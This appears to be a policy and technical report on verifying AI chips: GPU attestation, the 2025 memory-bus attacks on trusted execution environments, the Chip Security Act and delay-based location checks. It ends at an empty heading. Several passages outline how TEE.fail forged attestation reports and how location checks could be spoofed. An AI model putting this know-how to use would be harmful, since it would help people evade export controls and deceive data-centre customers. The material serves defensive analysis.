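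Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Super Micro later announced that an outside investigation had found no malicious hardware on its boards. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, which Super Micro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, so the report is weak evidence that the attack happened.

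The attack Bloomberg described would still defeat a platform certificate. The chip would already be on the board when the server maker recorded the components, and nothing would require it to report a serial number. Finding it would require physically comparing the board with its design, by eye or by X-ray. The server maker could do this more easily than the buyer because it has the design files.

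### How far the method reaches AI servers

Intel still offers the system that NIST tested. Intel says the system's parts file covers the processor, storage, memory and add-in cards, which could include a plug-in GPU. It doesn't say whether the automatic comparison checks a GPU's serial number, or how the system handles the large multi-GPU boards in many AI servers. Intel names Meta as a user, but for Meta employees' devices.

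AMD makes both server processors and AI accelerators. Its Device Provenance Service supplies a signed hardware bill of materials for an individual chip. A customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number, and AMD returns details such as the chip's factory, production lot, wafer and position on the wafer. Customers can also submit an existing bill of materials to check that AMD issued it and that nobody has altered it.

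This gives much more detail about a chip's origin than a platform certificate does. But the service initially focuses on AMD's own silicon, with larger assemblies to follow, so a buyer can't use it to check whether a server maker fitted the right memory or network card. The barcode can also be copied, like a serial-number sticker, and a copy brings up a genuine record for the wrong chip.

Some GPUs and network cards can already prove their identity with a secret key. Diamond and colleagues suggest extending their design in future with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets a computer communicate securely with its components. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs use SPDM to present a certificate and sign challenges, and can also report on their firmware.

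A valid response shows that the GPU is genuine, but not that it belongs in that server. If a technician swaps one genuine GPU for another, the replacement will also pass. The server maker would need to put each GPU's certificate in the signed list so that the buyer can match the individual chips. The same goes for network cards. Everything needed for this exists, but the NIST project did not combine it.

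Eclypsium now sells a version of its scanner for AI infrastructure. In *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company claims that it can produce bills of materials for GPU servers and compare their firmware with more than 15 million known-good images. The document is sales material and gives no test results. A list that a buyer makes by scanning a delivered server helps to spot later changes, but the buyer still needs the maker's list to detect a swap that happened before the scan.

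### What Section 1513 requires

Eclypsium also claims that its bills of materials satisfy "supply chain provenance requirements" in Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026. The president signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The section's text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), contains no explicit requirement of this kind and no mention of hardware provenance, platform certificates or bills of materials.

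Section 1513 instead requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning", as well as tampering and insider threats. Its strictest rules should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department could reasonably decide that the framework calls for signed parts lists, but the statute doesn't require them. The department must also weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

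The section is unclear about how much hardware it covers. It defines the technology as an AI system and "all associated components", but every example it gives is software, data or a method. The reference to counterfeit parts suggests that Congress had hardware in mind too. The section covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so a company that only sells servers may fall outside it.

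Section 1512, a neighbouring provision, requires a security policy for the AI systems the department uses. That policy must also address counterfeit parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

Section 1513 does not bind contractors directly. The department must first develop the framework and then write it into its contracting rules, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Congress set no deadline for either step and asked only for a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026.

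## Nvidia GPU attestation and the 2025 memory-bus attacks

NVIDIA supports attestation on its Hopper data-centre GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and on the next generation, Blackwell. Attestation lets a buyer check a GPU's identity and firmware without relying on a serial-number sticker.

NVIDIA built GPU attestation for customers who rent GPUs in someone else's data centre and want to hide their data and AI models from its operator. The customer's work runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the operator. Before sending anything secret, the customer asks for a report to confirm that the protection is real and switched on.

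NVIDIA also presents attestation as evidence of what happened to a GPU on its way to the buyer. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) claim that hardware makers' methods let a customer detect any meaningful change made during shipping. A GPU's attestation report only partly supports this claim, because it covers firmware and settings but not the whole board.

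### How a GPU proves its identity and firmware

Every H100 has a device identity key burned into its fuses at the factory, and NVIDIA's certificate authority issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page from Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software. The certificate chains back to NVIDIA's root certificate.

When the GPU starts, secure boot allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run, and the hardware then blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. The GPU also measures its firmware and selected settings. Measuring the chip's entire state would be impractical because it is too large and much of it changes constantly.

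The check then goes as follows:

1. The verifier, which is the software that will judge the report, receives or generates a fresh random number.
2. The driver on the host computer passes this number to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns a signed report containing the number and its measurements, along with its certificates.
4. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.
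5. It checks the signature, and checks that the report contains the right random number. A recording of an earlier report would contain a different one.
6. It reads the driver and firmware versions and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions.
7. It compares the measurements with the reference values.

The customer's programs can use the GPU only after the check succeeds.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 entries for each GPU in the current version of the verdict. Besides the checks above, they include the chip's model, whether secure boot is on, whether the debugging functions are off, and whether a firmware hash in the GPU's certificate matches the report. NVIDIA uses this kind of hash in one of its network processors to cover the hardware configuration and two stages of firmware.

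Anyone can download the reference values from NVIDIA's public server, which holds files for GPU drivers and firmware, as well as for network cards and switches. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, explains how to query the server.

A customer can run the verifier on its own computer or use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. Intel (2026), which offers a service that checks Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together, points out that even a local verifier gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. The customer therefore relies on NVIDIA alone to certify the keys, sign the firmware, publish the expected hashes and list revoked certificates. An insider who could sign both firmware and reference values could make malicious firmware pass every customer's check.

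### A report that passes and one that fails

Intel's documentation includes a sample verdict for two Blackwell GPUs that passed. The table shows the first GPU next to an invented case in which it runs different firmware. The hashes are also invented and are shortened to four characters.

| Check | GPU that passes | GPU with different firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Valid, not revoked | Valid, not revoked |
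| Random number | Match | Match |
| Signature on the report | Valid | Valid |
| Firmware version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| NVIDIA's reference values | Found, signature valid | Found, signature valid |
| Expected firmware hash | 4b7e | 4b7e |
| Reported firmware hash | 4b7e | c81a |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

In the failing case, the chip is genuine and its report is fresh, but the chip is running something other than the firmware NVIDIA published under that version number. Secure boot should have blocked any firmware without NVIDIA's signature, so the most likely explanations are a signed build that NVIDIA never released publicly or a flaw that let an attacker bypass secure boot.

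An early version of the verdict listed each mismatched measurement with its expected and reported values. The current entries show only success or failure for the GPU's measurements as a whole, so an investigator may have to check the original report to find out what differs.

Old firmware with a known flaw can still pass attestation, because the verifier downloads the reference values for whatever version the GPU reports. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind a flawed release's reference values, but a cautious customer would also set a minimum version.

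In Intel's sample, the certificate for the GPU's own key expires on 31 December 9999. In practice, the GPU can prove its identity for as long as it works, no matter how many times it changes owners, unless NVIDIA revokes the certificate. Revocation makes the check fail, but it doesn't disable the chip, which can still run ordinary work with confidential mode off.

A GPU can also fail attestation because of a harmless change. NVIDIA has published an advisory about one such case, which affects Hopper GPUs with faulty memory. A diagnostic procedure can permanently switch off a bad memory channel by burning fuses, so the owner doesn't have to return the GPU. The repair changes one of the attestation measurements. The reference values for five older driver versions don't allow for this change, so a repaired GPU running one of them fails the check.

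NVIDIA recommends upgrading the driver to version 550.127.05 or later. It also suggests showing the advisory to security staff who are worried about a failure. Upgrading is much better, because a repaired GPU should then pass attestation. Staff who get used to blaming mismatches on memory repairs could dismiss a real attack.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing attestation shows that a chip holding a key certified by NVIDIA has just reported the measurements. This is strong evidence of the chip's identity and maker, and good evidence that its firmware is the published version.

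Nvidia GPU attestation, like any check of a device identity key, doesn't show who owns the chip or where it is. A location check can use the same key but also needs other evidence.

Passing attestation shows that NVIDIA signed and published the firmware, not that the firmware is benign. NVIDIA acknowledges a similar limit for the customer's own software, since a protected environment ensures that the verified program runs but does not address vulnerabilities in it.

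The report also can't show what the GPU was used for, such as whether it trained a particular model or sat idle all week. The measurements cover firmware and settings, and the GPU reports them before the customer's programs start.

The attestation report doesn't reflect physical changes around the chip, such as an added listening device or a move to a different server. NVIDIA's claim about detecting changes in transit holds for altered GPU firmware but not for the machine around the GPU.

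### Why the GPU relies on the host processor

A program on the host processor (CPU) loads the AI model, sends it to the GPU and collects the results. If the data-centre operator could read that program's memory, protecting the GPU would achieve little. Intel says that a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE".

NVIDIA therefore requires a host processor with its own TEE, either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), preferably the newer SEV-SNP. Both create a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the operator's software. The virtual machine and the GPU establish a shared key and use it to encrypt what they send each other.

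The host processor also produces attestation reports, signed with keys that trace back to Intel or AMD. These reports can include measurements of the software inside the virtual machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE can sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. Evidence about the workload therefore comes mainly from the host.

Intel's service checks the processor's report itself, forwards the evidence for up to eight GPUs to NVIDIA, and returns one combined result. Intel recommends this over checking the GPU alone.

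A Hopper or Blackwell GPU has its memory inside the same sealed package as the processor, where it is hard to reach without damaging the chip. The host's main memory is usually more exposed because it sits on separate plug-in modules and exchanges data with the processor over wires on the board, called the memory bus. Encryption is supposed to make this traffic useless to anyone who intercepts it.

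### What changed with Blackwell and Rubin

In servers with several GPUs, Hopper encrypted data moving between the host and a GPU, but not data moving between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. Blackwell encrypts NVLink too. It also supports a faster link that encrypts data in hardware, although the processor, firmware and driver all have to support it.

The newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA presented at the CES trade show in 2026, contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus in the rack, and NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE. NVIDIA now also documents attestation for the NVLink 6 switch chip and several network chips.

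The Rubin rack also uses NVIDIA's own host processor, the Vera CPU, which has confidential-computing functions, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. With Hopper and Blackwell, customers usually had evidence from two companies, NVIDIA for the GPU and Intel or AMD for the host. Vera Rubin customers depend on NVIDIA for both, so a single compromised company could falsify all of the evidence.

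Checking a rack is harder than checking a GPU, because dozens of valid attestation reports don't prove that the chips are all in the same rack. NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed this as an open problem at a conference in June 2026. They want to bind the components together so that an attacker cannot substitute one or relay a report from elsewhere. Researchers had already demonstrated such an attack in autumn 2025.

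### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection of its main memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory and, according to Intel (2025), applied to its third-generation Xeon processors. TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

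WireTap became public on 30 September. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers extracted a key that let them forge reports from SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, recounts how the researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network and obtain the test network's shared secret. Secret Network is a blockchain that relies on TEEs to keep data private.

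TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, followed on 28 October. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) again put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. An earlier attack on the memory bus had cost about $170,000, so companies had been able to dismiss the risk as limited to well-funded laboratories. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, but whoever runs the server normally has that.

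In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine and could then sign reports for software that had no TEE protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also extracted a signing key from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on a server with AMD's Zen 5 processors.

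They also got GPU workloads to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection, by combining a forged report from the host with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. They demonstrated this on two applications, one for running programming notebooks and one for using a language model. A customer of either would have seen a successful check and could have sent private data to an unprotected machine.

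TEE.fail's attack on NVIDIA exploited the missing link between the GPU's attestation report and the host's. The GPU's signature still showed that the report came from a genuine NVIDIA chip, but the chip was in another machine. Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting a key from a GPU, and they could not fake a report from a GPU that didn't exist. Schneier's claim that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections of all three chipmakers, and that nobody can trust them once the attack is complete, therefore needs qualifying for NVIDIA.

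The evidence for the attacks is strong, since the researchers demonstrated them on several real systems and Intel and AMD both acknowledged the work. Some demonstrations used test networks rather than live services, and there is no sign of criminal use in the published accounts. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show whether NVIDIA's Vera CPU has the same weakness. The promise to encrypt every bus doesn't rule it out, because the Intel and AMD servers also encrypted their memory.

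### The makers' replies

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Before the researchers published, both companies had excluded physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to resist.

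A software update would not solve the problem. Intel has indicated that it can't change how its current processors encrypt memory, because the method is built into the circuits. Chuang and colleagues (2026) expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They recommend a different kind of memory encryption, but more research is needed to make it work for the large memories of modern servers.

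NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Thiergart and colleagues observe that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" ones. They promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as those using devices that read traffic on the wires to DDR memory. Their paper came out ten weeks before TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment to read that traffic.

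The paper also states that Intel's and AMD's technology protects the data in the host's memory. NVIDIA was therefore promising customers something its partners had explicitly declined to promise. A buyer who read only NVIDIA's paper would have had good reason to think the memory bus was safe.

### Trusting only certain sites

If a processor can't resist physical attacks, the customer needs to know that it is in a building where attackers can't reach it. Most proposals since TEE.fail try to add this information to the attestation report.

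| Proposal | Who vouches for the site | State in 2026 | Insider who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Whoever maintains the list | Some blockchain networks are introducing it | The person who adds entries |
| Cloud company's signature | Microsoft or Amazon | In use | Staff with access to the signing keys |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Any company that runs the server | Intel has published it but not the tools | The company itself |
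| Proof of Cloud | Witnesses who inspect the hardware | Only the first of three levels works | A witness, or a host who moves the server later |

Microsoft's cloud already adds a signature showing that a virtual machine runs in one of its data centres. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines have no equivalent. *Physical integrity* explains that because Google publishes the firmware, anyone can run it on a suitable server of their own and get a report that looks as if it came from Google. It adds that Google is reportedly working on a fix.

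Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Unlike a shipping paper, this custody record would be cryptographically tied to the chip. Resetting the processor gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement, so a new holder can't keep using that endorsement. AMD has announced nothing comparable.

Proof of Cloud instead relies on human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls specific hardware. It plans to publish the results in a register that nobody can edit undetected. The higher levels, which would add cryptographic links and continuous monitoring, don't exist yet. Visiting every processor is slow, and a visit is weak evidence of who controls the hardware a month later. An operator could also stage a room of servers for a witness, much as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly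 did.

Blockchain networks reacted quickly because many had let anyone with a valid report join. According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response either already had further admission rules or added some. Secret Labs, the company behind Secret Network, told customers they did not need to do anything because physical access was "essentially impossible" in its cloud environments.

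That reassurance is reasonable for attacks by outsiders, because large cloud companies protect their data centres with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. It is weaker for attacks by insiders, because technicians open servers as part of their jobs. Schneier gives three minutes as the time TEE.fail takes and *Physical integrity* gives about fifteen, and neither is long for a maintenance visit.

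Governments could also pressure an operator. *Physical integrity* warns that US authorities can demand data from a cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer. Its main example is the national security letter, which is a demand for records, so it is doubtful that one could force a company to tamper with a server. The author also suggests that a government could obtain root keys from Intel or AMD, but admits this is speculative.

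### When the holder is the suspect

The 2025 attacks show that attestation is reliable only if nobody tampers with the server, and whoever holds the hardware is best placed to tamper with it. The customer therefore still has to trust the holder's locks, guards and technicians, although companies sell attestation as a substitute for that trust. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises it as part of a "zero-trust architecture", and VentureBeat writes that security managers can verify cloud systems cryptographically instead of relying on contracts.

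Some specialists think the industry set the wrong goal. *Physical integrity* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple in 2025, as saying that trying to remove the host from the circle of trust is a bad idea. She thinks the real benefit is making it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. She adds that a cloud company has no business reason to steal from its customers, since one whistleblower could destroy it.

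Her argument works well for a company renting GPUs from a large cloud provider, because the provider wants to keep its customers, its buildings are secure, and attestation makes it harder for individual employees to spy. The argument fails for a smuggler or a government that wants to conceal what its chips are doing. Either one owns the building, employs the technicians and can spend as long as it likes on each server, and $1,000 of equipment costs very little compared with one AI server.

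A remote report from a holder under suspicion is therefore weak evidence about the host and its workload, even if every check passes. The GPU's own signature is better evidence because TEE.fail did not compromise the GPU's key, but the signature doesn't show which machine or building the GPU is in.

An on-site check with the server disconnected, like the one that could have exposed the alleged Super Micro dummies, would close much of this gap. The inspector should also bring trusted software to start the server, and can verify the certificates and measurements later, off-site.

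## The Chip Security Act: checking where an accelerator is

A GPU's signature identifies the chip that replied, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad, using this method or a physical alternative such as an audit. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, names Senator Tom Cotton's S. 1705 as the Senate companion.

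### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page reproduces the House action record containing the tally. The committee voted for a substitute, a rewritten text that replaces the original.

The Senate later put the Act into its version of the annual defence authorisation act. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed. The report relies on unnamed sources, and negotiators had not yet released the text. The Chip Security Act was not law on 4 December. It will probably become law, because Congress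 has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century. In November, the Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### What exporters would have to do

A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) sets out the requirements in detail, though a House committee adopted a later text and some details may have changed. Both the draft and the committee's version, as described in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, include location verification, reports of diversion and a study of further safeguards.

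The draft covers advanced chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 3A001.z, and computers that contain them. It excludes products that their makers don't market for AI data centres, such as consumer graphics cards, even though workshops have reportedly rebuilt such cards for data centres.

The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to make location verification a condition of export. The bill the U.S. House of Representatives received in May 2025 had allowed 180 days. The July draft accepts several kinds of check:

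| Accepted check | Insider who could falsify it |
|---|---|
| Regular audits or stock counts at the approved site | The auditor, or the customer's staff who prepare the site |
| Regular certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips | The company's own managers |
| Timed messages between the chip and a trusted landmark server, a computer at a known location | Anyone who extracts the chip's key, or the landmark's operator |
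| Another method that the Commerce Department finds reliable | Depends on the method |

An exporter could therefore comply without any technical check of the chip. Eastland describes the final version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so it seems to keep this option. A stock count in a warehouse is the kind of check that the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly staged.

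The reporting duty falls on whoever holds the export licence, which may be the chipmaker, a server maker or a distributor. The holder must promptly tell BIS if it obtains credible information that a chip is not at the place named in the licence application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or faked its location. A company that asks few questions will have little to report, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that existing BIS guidance already forbids exporters to "self-blind" by avoiding such information.

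The draft also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user. BIS has no such record. Avellar and Grunewald explain that its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has shipped over time, not how many are at a site today.

Within a year of enactment, the department would also have to study stronger mechanisms. The study would cover their cost, their effect on the chip's performance, any vulnerabilities they might introduce, and the cost of defeating them at scale. The department could then require the mechanisms it chose, giving the industry up to two more years.

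The draft says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or special location hardware. This wording doesn't prevent the department from using other powers to require them.

### How a reply time becomes a distance

In delay-based verification, a landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the responder is at most about 150*t* km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the limit to about 100*t* km.

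*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the rule as *r* = ½*ρκc*, where *r* is the greatest possible distance, *ρ* is the round-trip time, *c* is the speed of light and *κ* is the signal's speed as a fraction of *c*.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 6 ms, the responder is within 900 km, or within 600 km if the signal travelled through fibre. The chip that sent the reply cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away and a round trip would take at least 17 ms at the speed of light, or 26 ms through fibre.

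The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because much of Malaysia and Indonesia also lies within 600 km. Further landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta would narrow the area to where all the circles overlap.

An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look nearer than the speed of light allows. Congestion, indirect cables and virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through an intermediate server, also delay replies. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence of where it is. A GPU that takes 40 ms to answer might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a badly routed connection.

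Real networks are much slower than light, so distance estimates based only on the speed of light tend to be too loose. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline, proposes timing messages between landmarks to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. Each landmark would then contact the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply, since temporary congestion can only add time. Investigators would act only on a pattern of suspicious results over hours or days.

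This calibration makes the estimate more precise but easier to fool. If ordinary traffic takes 40 ms to cover 2,600 km and back, a smuggled chip at that distance with a private, nearly straight cable might answer in 26 ms and appear to be only about 1,700 km away. *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes such attacks as costly and likely to leave other traces. The attacks can't make a signal travel faster than the physical limit, so a 6 ms reply would still rule out Shenzhen.

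### Keeping the key in the chip

The timing locates whatever device sends the reply. If the landmark accepted unsigned replies, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen, so the GPU has to sign the random number with its device identity key. If the computer in Singapore forwards the number to Shenzhen for signing, its reply will arrive too late.

The GPU needs to sign each timed reply itself because it usually relies on the host processor to communicate over the internet. If the GPU signs only once, to open the connection, and the host then answers the timed messages, the GPU could be in Shenzhen while a host in Singapore supplies the fast replies. Each millisecond the GPU spends signing adds as much as 150 km to the greatest possible distance, so slow signing makes the check less precise.

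Even then, the check locates whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. Someone who extracted a GPU's key could leave a copy on a computer in Singapore, ship the GPU to China and pass every check. The TEE.fail researchers did not report extracting a GPU's key, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well the key in an H100 is protected.

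In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a key, which someone with physical access might extract. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A larger trial would need to show that the method can tell thousands of GPUs of the same model apart, and that a fast computer can't imitate one of them.

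### Tests and measured accuracy

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also uses a physical fingerprint, and combines it with network timing. In its tests, the system used 167 landmarks from RIPE's public internet-measurement network to place an old NVIDIA V100 within 270 km of its declared site, and it rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a much newer Blackwell B200 to within 44 km. The B200 was in a region with more landmarks nearby.

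These are good results, but two GPUs are a very small sample. An error of 270 km is small enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but too large for sites near a border. The Taiwan Strait, for example, is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends more landmarks in such places, or authenticated satellite positioning, which would require the data centre to install an antenna.

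The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, points to working prototypes on H100s but gives no figure for their accuracy. Most of the other evidence comes from ordinary computers. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks, so separate tests are needed in Southeast Asia, where much of the alleged smuggling takes place.

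### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

NVIDIA already offers data-centre customers free software based on a similar idea, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent sends data on the GPUs' condition and activity to a service NVIDIA runs, and the customer can see its GPUs on a map. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code and describes the agent as read-only. According to TechSpot, it can't switch a GPU off.

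The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, with accuracy "comparable to other internet-based services". Neither the article nor NVIDIA's own description gives an accuracy figure. Without one, BIS can't judge how much confidence to place in a location report.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small fraction of those NVIDIA has sold (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are still there. It has not disclosed penalties for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's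 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs, but its attestation function works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This seriously weakens location checks on Hopper, because the agent runs on a server that the suspected smuggler may control, and its published source code makes it easier to write a program that imitates it. For the newer GPUs, the signed report makes it much harder to report a chip that doesn't exist. The report doesn't prove the chip's location unless the GPU also signs the timed replies, and NVIDIA doesn't say whether the GPU does this.

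NVIDIA holds the location records, so an insider there could change a location or suppress an alarm. The company also earns money from the customers it monitors. A BIS officer could check the records independently by choosing chips from them and visiting those chips in person.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing NVIDIA and AMD chips. Some trackers were on the shipping boxes, and others were inside the packaging or the servers.

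A tracker with its own battery works while the server is boxed and the GPU has no power to respond to a landmark. But it shows only its own location, and anyone who finds it can leave it behind in the approved warehouse. Resellers in China told Reuters that they search servers for trackers. Because the method depends on secrecy, it suits an investigation of a particular buyer better than routine monitoring.

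### What happens between checks

Shipping papers record a handover once. Regular location checks add dated evidence of where a chip was afterwards, which the buyer can't produce by printing another document. In the Super Micro case, landmarks near Company-1's supposed data centre would have received no reports from the servers. The missing reports might have alerted Super Micro's compliance staff months before the August 2025 audit.

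But a chip can fail to reply for many innocent reasons. New servers can sit in a warehouse for weeks, data centres lose their connections and technicians take machines offline for repair. Avellar and Grunewald warn that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and storage. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes requiring owners to report resale and decommissioning, which helps only if they report honestly. A chip that stops replying because it is now on an isolated network in China looks the same as one that has broken down.

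The interval between checks also matters. The alleged diversions of spring 2025 took only a few weeks, so one quarterly check could have taken place just before the first shipment and the next after the last. A daily check would have revealed the first missing servers within about a day if they had already been running, but no sooner than the warehouse records if they had never been switched on.

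Avellar and Grunewald propose using delay-based checks continuously, video inspections periodically, and site visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. They rate delay-based checks and site visits as highly effective, but video as only moderately effective because a customer can stage or fabricate it. They also suggest asking customers to return a randomly chosen chip at short notice. A customer whose chips were in China would struggle to do this on time, and this check works even if the chip has never been switched on.

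None of these checks would detect a Chinese company renting GPUs that stay in Malaysia, because the chips are at their licensed location and every reply arrives on time.

### Objections and replies

Trade associations for the technology and chip industries argue that location verification is untested and needs years of review. They want proof that it works "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that this demand is circular, because nobody will deploy it worldwide to produce the proof. It adds that NVIDIA has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

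NVIDIA's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The associations are still right to worry about scale, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If NVIDIA checked 100,000 GPUs every day and 0.1% of the checks wrongly placed a GPU outside its approved area, investigators would receive 100 false alarms a day. Repeating the suspicious measurements would remove many of these alarms, but not those caused by a permanently slow route. A trial with published error rates would address the objection much better than another prototype.

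Cost is a weaker objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that setting up and maintaining several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Owners would also have to adjust their firewalls, and somebody would have to investigate the alarms. Even if the total were many times higher, it would be small next to the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

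Security concerns deserve more weight. A data centre would have to exchange messages with outside servers and perhaps run another program on every host, and a flaw in either could let an attacker in. Location records would also show competitors or foreign intelligence services where valuable machines are. Supporters answer that chips already send out data on temperature and power use, so adding location changes little. This argument is persuasive for customers who already use such monitoring, but not for laboratories that isolate their servers from the internet.

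Foreign buyers may also suspect that a tracking system hides a means of control, as Chinese regulators did with NVIDIA's H20. Fleet Intelligence's read-only design and the July draft's wording on kill switches both address this fear. But *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that chips could eventually slow down or shut off after failed checks, once the system has proved accurate and secure. So it is not unreasonable for a buyer to expect that a reporting tool will later be used to shut chips off. Supporters hope buyers will get something in return, and the draft would have the Commerce Department consider easier exports for products with good security mechanisms.

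### Restricting sales instead

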